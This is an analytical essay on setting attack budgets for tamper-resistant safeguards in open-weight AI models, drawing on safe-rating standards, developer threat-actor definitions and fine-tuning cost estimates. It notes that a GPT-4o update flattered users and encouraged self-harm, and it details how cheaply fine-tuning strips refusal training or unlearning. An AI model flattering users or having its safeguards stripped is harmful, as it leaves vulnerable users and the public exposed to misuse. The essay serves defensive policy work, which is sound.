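# How much fine-tuning an open-weight model's safeguards should withstand at each hazard tier

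## What an attack budget is and why open-weight models need one

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually build safeguards into the weights so that the model will not help with tasks such as making a biological weapon, but anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove those safeguards by training the model further. An attack budget is the computing power, data, expertise and time that an attacker is assumed to have, and a safeguard must withstand an attack that uses all of it. A safeguard that stops a hobbyist with one graphics card may not stop a funded laboratory, so a rule that requires resistance to tampering has to specify how much.

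A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Its weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection, and they hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 contributors, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The network predicts each next token, and after every batch of text the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Each adjustment is a training step. Fine-tuning is the same process on a much smaller dataset, starting from weights that have already been trained. Researchers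 measure the size of a fine-tuning attack in steps, tokens or FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a fine-tuning run can cost a few hundred dollars or less. An attacker who starts from released weights doesn't have to pay for development.

### What disappears when the weights go public

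A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards outside the weights. It can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why none of these safeguards carry over to an open release. A filter is a separate program, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave it out. Monitoring and account bans work only while requests pass through the developer's servers. After release, only the safeguards inside the weights still constrain a hostile user.

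The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or rehosted. The developer can release a repaired version, but nobody can make users install it. A version without safeguards also spreads as easily as the original, so one capable attacker can remove the safeguards for many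 people who could not do it themselves.

The developer therefore has to decide before release how strong the safeguard will be, and the safeguard has to last as long as the capability it restricts stays dangerous. This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. In February 2026, *TamperBench* (2026) put the lag at several months, when leading closed-model developers were warning that their own systems might be crossing dangerous thresholds. gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

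### Hiding a capability and withholding it

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This teaches the model to decline such requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights, so an attacker needs little data to undo the training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites early results in which one team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute, and another broke safety training with roughly one hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

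Data filtering works earlier: the developer leaves hazardous documents out of the training data, so the model never learns what they contain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that no later user can reactivate a capability the model never had (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). An attacker has to add the capability, which means finding the relevant material, telling good material from bad and turning it into training data before fine-tuning begins. Where useful documents are scarce or hard for a layperson to judge, this could cost far more than the computing, so an attack budget needs entries for data and expertise as well as compute.

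Unlearning aims at the same result by training a finished model further so that it loses the hazardous knowledge. Often the knowledge remains. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to that knowledge. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model a hazardous science, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. A developer who claims to have removed a capability should be able to show that an attacker needs hazardous data to restore it.

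It is less certain how much protection that need for data gives. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether obtaining the data is a real bottleneck. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. In one experiment they describe, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a text containing the answer. Filtering out whole scientific fields seems to give durable protection, but filtering for toxicity or narrow scientific topics does not, and OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Cybersecurity may be harder still, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

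### Why resistance needs an amount

Casper and colleagues state that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make the work more burdensome. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image generators, excludes attacks that train a replacement from scratch on the protected model's outputs, because no defence inside the weights could stop them even in principle. Since every safeguard can be undone, "tamper-resistant" means little without a statement of how much fine-tuning the safeguard withstands.

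Safe-makers have the same problem, and they deal with it by rating a safe against a stated attack. In a summary of the American standard UL 1037, the testing company Intertek gives the rule for one class of security container: it must resist a listed set of tools for a net working time of ten minutes. The European standard EN 1143-1, which the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces in its 2012 edition, goes further and puts a price on the attack. A test team studies the design documents, picks the tools and method it thinks will beat the safe most cheaply, and calculates a score in resistance units:

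resistance value = (minutes of tool use × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values

The coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that might reveal a burglar. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to obtain and transport, and the knowledge needed to use it well. Ten minutes with a tool that has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25 comes to 125 units. Grade III requires at least 120 units for complete access and grade IV requires 180, so a safe that opens fully under this attack can earn grade III at best. The scale for safes runs from 30 units at grade 0 to 1,350 at grade X.

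A claim about a model needs the same parts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a guarantee against fine-tuning relative to a class of attack datasets, a family of attack methods and a threshold. A guarantee against one method covers only that method, so a guarantee against the family has to hold for every method in it. If an attacker can prepare the model before the counted training steps begin, a guarantee stated in compute also has to specify how much compute that preparation uses.

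Let B be the attack budget and ε the level of dangerous capability at which a model gives meaningful help with harm. A safeguard meets its budget if the model's dangerous capability stays below ε after every attack that requires B or less. Equivalently, the circumvention cost, defined as the resources required by the least demanding attack that reaches ε, must be greater than B. One successful attack within the budget refutes the claim that a safeguard meets it, while failed attacks can only make the claim more plausible. In practice, B combines compute, data, expertise and time, and an attacker may have plenty of one and little of another.

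A burglar attacking a safe risks being heard, and EN 1143-1 accounts for noise through a tool coefficient applied to each minute of the attack. That coefficient has no real counterpart for open-weight models, because a person can fine-tune a downloaded model without being detected and start again from a fresh copy after a failed attempt. The remaining constraints are the attacker's means, knowledge and patience. According to the standard, real burglaries are also likely to take considerably longer than test attacks. A developer should not count on that margin, since attackers may have years to work on a released model and better methods than the original testers had.

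### Why the amount should differ by hazard tier

A hazard tier is a level of dangerous capability defined in a developer's or regulator's framework, usually with stricter precautions at higher levels. For example, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a policy at the AI company Anthropic under which a model that crosses a defined capability threshold triggers stronger evaluations, deployment safeguards and security.

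Tse and colleagues, for example, sort open-weight models into three zones by overall risk, which depends partly on capability. A model is in the green zone if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer may release it in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends release.

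As a guide to budgets, the scheme requires almost nothing of safeguards in the green zone, where the model is acceptable without them. Red-zone models aren't released, so they need no budget. The budget matters most in the yellow zone. Tse and colleagues see the main difference between open and closed models there, because identity checks and content filters no longer work once the weights are out. Staged release postpones this problem. Z.AI gave vetted security partners the first access to its GLM-5.3 model, widened access later and published the full weights last, after which only the built-in safeguards remained.

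The same fine-tuning requirement cannot suit every open-weight model. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule required all of them to withstand $10,000 worth of fine-tuning. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that requirement would hardly delay a group already prepared to pay for a laboratory. If a model's worst plausible misuse is writing spam, the requirement would prevent very little harm, and meeting it could make the model less capable and take more training. Casper and colleagues report that defences which survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency, and that one filtering method removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, tamper-resistance training took about 36 hours on a single graphics card, on top of 35 hours for the protective training it was meant to preserve.

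The Malaysian edition of the safe standard contains an example of a graded rule. An annex matches the safe's resistance grade to the secrecy of official material: grades 0 and 1 for restricted documents, 2 and 3 for confidential, 4 and 5 for secret, and 5 or higher for top secret.

To fill in such a table for AI models, a rule-maker needs to tie the numbers to an outside cost, here called a peg. The two main candidates are a from-scratch peg and a substitute peg. The first requires that removing the safeguard cost at least as much as training an equally capable model without the released weights, or a set share of that cost. The second requires that removing it cost at least as much as adapting another available model to the same harmful purpose.

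Tse and colleagues describe tamper-resistant training as an attempt to make removing safeguards more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. They also advise developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and tools allow. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that substitutes matter because two equally capable models can call for different release policies if attackers have different alternatives to them.

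### What exists so far

Some existing tiered frameworks also sort attackers by skill and resources. *TamperBench* lets researchers compare models and defences by applying a common set of attacks and measuring how harmful each model becomes and how useful it remains. It does not define what result would be good enough for a given level of hazard. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for such tests and no agreement on whether to count tokens, steps, compute or effort. The only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release was gpt-oss.

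As of early December 2026, no developer, regulator or standards body appears to have published a rule that assigns an attack budget to each hazard tier. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated", although a United Nations scientific panel had said in July that shared thresholds were urgently needed. Under their framework, developers make a holistic judgement of the deployment environment, the likely sources of threat, the model's capabilities and society's resilience, but no zone has an attack budget.

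## Choosing the attackers that each hazard tier must withstand

A rule-maker has to decide whose resources to count before it can set an amount of compute or data. Several AI developers have partly made that decision in their safety frameworks, which describe the people a dangerous capability would help. Those people usually have more skill and money at the higher tiers. The descriptions need some adapting for open-weight models, because the developers mostly had hosted models in mind, where an attacker must get past account controls or steal the weights.

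### The attackers in developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower tier if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher tier if "a well-resourced team" could use it in place of the rare specialists on whom novel weapons now depend. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. In April 2026 the policy still used the phrase "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised the threshold in May, and the wording quoted here for the higher tier is from version 3.4, in force since July.

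The policy separately describes the attackers that a developer's protections should stop. At the lower tier, these are individuals and relatively small teams. At the higher tier, even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, including by using stolen or modified weights. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, the attackers also include users backed by leading states. These descriptions come close to naming an attacker for tampering at each tier, but they are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, and they don't specify how much fine-tuning safeguards should withstand. Anthropic's original policy did use a number for a related purpose, setting aside 1% of compute for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities in tests. In October 2024, the company replaced that figure with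 a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also moves from novices to experts as the tiers rise. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High tier if it gives meaningful help in creating known threats to "novice" actors, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It reaches the Critical tier if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human involvement. The cybersecurity tiers specify the model's capabilities but not its user. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August, the company had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra,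 a model it was about to release.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, covers state and non-state actors and distinguishes high-skill from low-skill ones. The actors in its chemical and biological thresholds range from small cells "of low or moderate skill actors" to a group "with extensive resources". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project that James Zhang submitted to Tsinghua University in June 2026, collects these phrases and similar wording from the policies of twelve developers.

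The most precisely described attacker in that collection comes from the developer Magic. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends "3 months and $1m in compute" and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The description covers skill, time and money, which are most of the elements of an attack budget. However, the figures are for the whole misuse of a model, not just the removal of a safeguard.

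Most of the other descriptions are much vaguer. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and Microsoft equates medium skill with a science or engineering education. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published very little about the attackers they plan for, although they cannot intervene after release.

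### Describing an attacker precisely

Zhang's remedy is a matrix with a row for each of six attributes and four or five levels in each row. A developer describes an attacker by choosing a level, or a range of levels, in every row, so an empty row shows that the developer has left something out. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial. A developer that has to describe its attacker before testing cannot switch to a weaker one after seeing the results.

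| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Runs a model independently | Builds tools and workflows around models | Modifies weights directly | Extends what the field can do |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful domain | None of relevance | Knows concepts, follows protocols | Has some expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Has intuitive mastery, innovates |
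| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to 4 | About 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth level) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
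| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | 24 hours to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Entering the developers' attackers in this matrix shows the gaps. Magic's undergraduate has a time horizon at level 4 and is on the border between financial levels 3 and 4. Anthropic's well-resourced team reaches at least financial level 4. For Anthropic's lower tier, the undergraduate science degree roughly sets the level of prior knowledge but leaves money and time unspecified, and a budget has to include both.

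The matrix is too coarse for this purpose at its fourth level of technical sophistication, which covers every direct change to the weights, from a small fine-tuning run to pre-training. Nearly the whole range of possible attack budgets therefore falls into one cell. Zhang's two worked examples are a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone for several months with under $1,000, and a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million and a horizon of about a week. Zhang places both below level 4, which implies that neither could fine-tune a model, but they might still hire someone who can or download a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed.

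Tse and colleagues divide attackers by what they can do to a model, and so separate the cases that Zhang's fourth level combines. They distinguish at least four types:

- Ordinary users do not modify weights. They rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get around a refusal) and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single computing node, meaning one server, and publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing models. These include LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights.
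- Professional teams have the engineering capacity to fine-tune the whole model and to build agents and other systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, proprietary data, money and compute comparable to a developer's own team.

On Tse and colleagues' scale, fine-tuning begins with the second of four types, whereas Zhang puts it at the fourth of five levels. Tse and colleagues' placement seems more accurate, because the simplest attacks are cheap and well documented. But they don't specify how much money or time each type has, so a rule-maker would have to get those figures elsewhere.

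An older scale, from the research organisation RAND's report on protecting model weights from theft, does have such figures. It defines five levels of operational capacity, which Zhang lists as amateur attempts, professional opportunistic efforts, cybercrime syndicates and insiders, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and those institutions' top-priority operations. A professional opportunistic effort, for example, involves one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000.

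RAND's levels rank attackers by their ability to break into a protected network, and nobody needs that ability to get public weights. Some developers rely on the difficulty of theft. Google DeepMind argues in its framework, as quoted by Zhang, that the actors who would gain most help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to match the ability of RAND's third group to steal a model. That argument is sensible for a hosted model. Once a developer publishes the weights, the same actors have them, and the safeguard must make up for the lost barrier. RAND's money and time figures could still be useful in an attack budget, but a claim that a safeguard resists "level 3 attackers" would be hard to interpret.

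### Planning for the attacker whom the capability newly enables

One way to match attackers to tiers is an enabled-actor rule, which follows the logic of the capability thresholds. Under this rule, the fine-tuning budget that safeguards must withstand at each tier equals the means of the strongest attacker who cannot cause the harm today but could with the model. A state weapons programme that already employs the necessary experts gains little from a released model, so stopping it from removing the safeguards prevents little harm. Someone who lacks the money or equipment to act on the model's advice could not cause the harm even after removing the safeguards.

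OpenAI and Anthropic have both used similar reasoning to decide which capabilities to restrict. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce the same outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy justified safeguards at its lower weapons tier on the ground that the capability "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such damage. Applied to Anthropic's current tiers, the rule would raise the budget from what a small group with undergraduate training can gather to what a team with millions of dollars can.

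The thresholds define attackers by what they know about weapons, but tampering takes money, data and skill with AI. Under OpenAI's definition, a poor student and a rich organisation whose members have only basic scientific training are both novices. An experienced machine-learning engineer with one undergraduate biology course might also qualify. If the safeguard has to stop everyone the capability newly enables, the budget must match what the best tamperers in that group can do. The lower tier could therefore need a much larger budget than the word "novice" suggests.

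A lack of expertise also stops ruling out attackers once a model can do the work alone. OpenAI's Critical tier includes models that complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. The user of such a model needs hardly any knowledge of biology, and after an open release the safeguard would be one of the few barriers left. The upper limit on the group's expertise is also unclear. Zhang notes that a model can act as an expert's collaborator or force multiplier even when it fills no gap in the expert's knowledge, so a capable programme that needs no help may still work faster with it.

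The enabled-actor rule also ignores how bad the harm would be. Suppose two models would enable the same kind of small group, one to kill dozens of people and the other to kill millions. Under the rule, both get the same budget, although a single failure of the second model's safeguards would be far worse.

### Raising the budget with the severity of harm

Under a severity rule, the fine-tuning budget a safeguard must withstand grows with the harm, because the safeguard must leave fewer attackers able to cause worse outcomes. How much the budget must grow depends on how quickly the number of attackers falls as their resources increase.

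The following calculation is an illustration and comes from no published framework. Let H be the harm from one successful misuse and N(B) the number of willing attackers whose means exceed the budget B. If each of them gets past the safeguard and succeeds once, the expected harm is H × N(B). The rule holds this product at the same level L in every tier. Suppose that the number of attackers follows a power law, where k sets how many there are overall and a sets how fast they thin out:

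N(B) = k × B^(−a)

Then H × k × B^(−a) = L, and solving for the budget gives

B = (k × H / L)^(1/a)

With k fixed, ten times the harm requires a budget 10^(1/a) times as large. When a = 1, ten times the budget leaves a tenth as many attackers, so ten times the harm requires ten times the budget. When a = 0.5, ten times the budget still leaves about a third of them, and reducing them to a tenth takes 100 times the budget. The table starts from an arbitrary budget of $10,000.

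| a | Budget if the harm is 10 times worse | Budget if the harm is 1,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about $32,000 | about $320,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 0.5 | $1 million | $10 billion |

The last figure is absurd as a requirement because an attacker with that much money could train a leading model from scratch, without any safeguards. The severity rule therefore needs an external limit, which a peg can supply.

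The number of willing attackers may also depend on the harm, since many people commit fraud but very few try to start a pandemic. In the formula, k and H appear only as a product, so if the harm is ten times worse but a tenth as many people want to cause it, the budget stays the same. The case for a much larger budget at the highest tiers therefore depends on willingness falling more slowly than severity rises. That may well be true for harms that could reach millions of people, but it needs an argument. The calculation also assumes that attackers do not share models whose safeguards they have removed with people who have less than B.

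The two rules work better together. N(B) can be limited to attackers whom the capability newly enables, which excludes established state programmes. The severity of the harm then determines how many of the remaining attackers the safeguard may fail to stop.

### What is known about real attackers

Estimating a would require counting the willing attackers whose means exceed each of at least two amounts, preferably several. The counts should include people who considered an attack and gave up, since a working model might have changed their minds. The data should also record skill with AI and access to specialised data. The sources Zhang assembled for the matrix include no such dataset.

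Zhang bases the scale of attackers' budgets mainly on a 2015 study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Individual cases fill in the rest of the scale, in 2026 dollars: about $75 at most for the stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010, roughly $900,000 for the attacks of September 11, and about $69 million for the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Some of the other figures are Zhang's own estimates from police disclosures and reports on terrorist financing. Zhang calls the top band preliminary because expensive operations are rare and their finances are hard to reconstruct.

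These figures show what attackers spent, which can be far less than they had. A stabbing costs little, however much money the attacker has. A plotter who spent $5,000 on a bomb might have found $50,000 for a more destructive weapon if one had been available, so past spending probably understates the budget a safeguard should withstand.

Forty cases are too few to estimate a precisely, as an example with invented counts shows. Suppose that 8 of the 40 plotters had more than $5,000 and 2 had more than $50,000. The number falls by a factor of four over a tenfold range, so a is about 0.6 and tenfold harm requires a budget about 46 times larger. If only 1 plotter had more than $50,000, a is about 0.9 and the multiplier is about 13, so a single case changes the required budget by a factor of more than three.

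The evidence on time is a little broader but no more relevant. The American Terrorism Study covers 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, but only 272 include usable dates. For these, Zhang reports planning-time quartiles of 20, 95 and 285 days, and 98% of the cases ended within three years. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the security company Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 12% stayed longer than six months. As Zhang acknowledges, the terrorism data measure preparation, while Mandiant's measure attacks in progress. Neither shows how long someone would keep trying to remove a model's safeguards. Still, a quarter of the dated terrorism cases took more than nine months to plan, so a time budget of only a few weeks would be hard to justify for the most serious harms.

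The severity rule supports larger budgets for worse harms, but there is too little data to determine how much larger. Even if a ranges only from 0.5 to 2, the budget after one tenfold step in severity could be anywhere from $32,000 to $1 million. The enabled-actor rule needs fewer statistics, because a developer can describe the attacker named in its own threshold and openly fill in any missing attributes. It seems the better starting point, with severity as a reason to choose the upper end of each band.

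### Tiered release and lower thresholds for open-weight models

Proposals for tiered release make openness depend on safety, so they are a natural place to set budgets. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that developers should release weights only to the extent that they have demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. For models above defined safety thresholds, they suggest downloads for verified researchers, or sandboxes where researchers can work with a model without holding its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

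Özcan and colleagues call for "concrete, testable safety criteria" for release decisions and for investment in tamper-resistant safeguards, and they ask government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds. But they do not name an attacker for any tier or say how much fine-tuning a safeguard should survive. In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel propose stricter release conditions for more advanced systems, but they do not specify an amount of fine-tuning either.

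On where the tiers should begin, Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model. An open release gives the model to all four types of attacker at once, without the developer's controls that would otherwise reduce some of the risk. The model should also be judged by the capability a well-resourced actor could bring out by fine-tuning, which may be well above what the released version displays.

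Tse and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about the size of this adjustment. Hosted models are less secure than the comparison implies, because customers can sometimes override safeguards through companies' paid fine-tuning services. The largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and modify, which keeps some attackers out. Defenders benefit from open weights too, and the framework allows thresholds to rise over time if the community becomes good at finding threats.

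Developers can also count the same risk twice when setting thresholds. Some already test models without their safeguards. Meta, for example, typically assigns a risk level using a version from before any safety measures were added. If a developer measures an open-weight model after the strongest fine-tuning it can manage, the result already includes what an attacker could bring out, so lowering the threshold for that reason as well would double-count the risk. The loss of monitoring and account controls does justify a lower threshold, however thorough the testing is, because no capability test measures it.

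Lowering the capability thresholds for open-weight models means that less capable models must resist tampering. A model that would need no special protection on a company's servers might need a safeguard that withstands a stated attack budget before an open release. The more fine-tuning the safeguard has been shown to withstand, the weaker the case for lowering the threshold, because fewer of the attackers who download the model can obtain the hazardous capability.

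## Converting an attacker into compute, data and expertise

Testing a safeguard against a chosen attacker requires knowing how much compute to rent, what data to collect and whom to hire. Most research on tamper resistance instead measures attacks in fine-tuning steps, examples or tokens, which are hard to convert into an attacker's resources.

The number of examples an attack processes depends on both the number of steps and the batch size, which the attacker chooses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest attacks from ten earlier studies. One study ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per batch, and another ran up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples per batch. If each study's maximums come from the same run, the first attack processed 3,000 examples and the second processed 64,000. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack ran for 10,000 steps with batches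 of 16, for a total of 160,000 examples. That is 20 times as many steps as the 500-step attack but 2.5 times its 64,000 examples.

Training examples vary in length from a sentence to several pages, so the number of examples doesn't measure how much text an attacker trains on. Counting tokens accounts for length, but a token takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. Counting operations accounts for batch size, text length and model size, and the count can be converted into money.

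### From tokens to dollars

Training on one token takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The compute for a fine-tuning run is therefore

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count toward the FLOP figure. The whole model still has to fit in the chips' memory, so an attacker may need more chips than the FLOP figure alone would require. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and doesn't compute gradients for the original ones, so it needs up to a third fewer operations.

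Two more steps give a price:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × hourly rental price × number of attempts

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from memory or other chips.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, to test whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would be hard to teach that material later. To filter the data, they compiled 6,178 scientific terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let the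 harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Three other models could answer 405 questions from the answer options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded them. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format, which hides the options from the model and compares the probabilities it assigns to each answer, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored 24% to 27%.

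The attackers then fine-tuned each model on 24,453 biology papers in four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo those added safeguards, but it gave the filtered models none of the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

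The result is a limited measure of safety. Every model failed when the attackers combined fine-tuning with relevant passages in the prompt. The models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions. Even the unfiltered model got only 43% of the questions right, so an attacker who restored everything that filtering had removed would still have a weak model. The study shows how much fine-tuning one safeguard withstood, but it cannot establish a circumvention cost for a weapon because it compares filtered models with unfiltered ones and does not define a level at which help becomes dangerous.

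Each run took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula (6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million), or 0.055% of the compute used to train the model on 550 billion tokens. An H200, the chip used for the attack, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, so one run would take about 9 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, or about 34 chip-hours, nearly four times this estimate.

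The 40% assumption already allows for one possible explanation, activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. In pre-training, it helped to raise the real number of operations per parameter and token from 6 to about 8.3. The pre-training chips, H100s with the same peak speed as the attack's, ran at 56% of that speed counting the repeated operations, and at about 41% counting only the formula's six. Counting only those six, the attack ran at about 10%. Pauses to test the model, small batches and research code that nobody had tuned for speed could all have contributed to the lower figure.

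The discrepancy may also be smaller than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues write that "these attacks" took about 17 hours, which could mean each run or all four runs against a model. If they meant all four, each run took 8.5 chip-hours and the formula is almost exactly right. Developers who report tampering tests should therefore give both the FLOP and the chip-hours for each run.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that renting an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour. An H200 has more memory and usually costs somewhat more, so the figures below are slightly low.

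| Basis | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50–$3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One run, by the formula at 40% utilisation | 9 | $22–$27 |
| One run, if it took 17 hours on two chips | 34 | $85–$102 |
| Four runs of 34 chip-hours | 136 | $340–$408 |
| Forty runs of 34 chip-hours | 1,360 | $3,400–$4,080 |

Some discussions of the study put the cost of the attack at about $200, which implies almost $6 per chip-hour. That is roughly twice the H100 price, but plausible for someone who rents a more expensive chip and wastes some time. On any of these estimates, the compute for a single run costs less than many people's monthly rent. The most tamper-resistant safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' comparison has therefore been shown to withstand an amount of compute that almost anyone could afford.

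### Counting the attempts

Attackers rarely find the best settings on the first try. They must choose how fast the weights change, how long to train and which method to use, and a poor choice can leave the safeguard intact or ruin the model. *TamperBench* allows 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, then keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. Forty full-length runs against a filtered model would cost about $4,000 at the slower recorded speed.

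This multiplier could be much smaller in practice. An attacker can try settings on short runs and pay for one long run at the end, and an experienced attacker will start closer to the right settings. If somebody publishes settings that work, later attackers need only one attempt. But a failed attempt costs an attacker only the compute rental, so the budget should still include as many attempts as the money and time allow, and a test report should state how many the testers made.

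An attacker with $1,000, the top of the lowest band in Zhang's matrix, could repeat the 34-hour attack about ten times. $10,000 would pay for almost a hundred runs, or a single run of about 30 billion tokens. The papers used in the attack contain only about 150 million different tokens, so that single run would repeat them about 200 times. More compute would probably stop helping long before then, and the attacker would need more data.

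### Whether data is the real bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues likewise argue that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, chips and skill for thousands more, at very little extra cost. Good data on a hazardous subject is harder to get. They note that WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, over a thousand times even the $200 estimate for compute. Material that would really help with a weapon, which WMDP deliberately avoids, could cost more still.

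The $200,000 figure, however, is a poor estimate of what an attacker's dataset would cost. It covers subjects besides biology and includes the cost of having experts write the test questions. The fine-tuning set consists of existing papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so its makers only had to select documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, but add that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model learns from it. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether data is a meaningful bottleneck at all.

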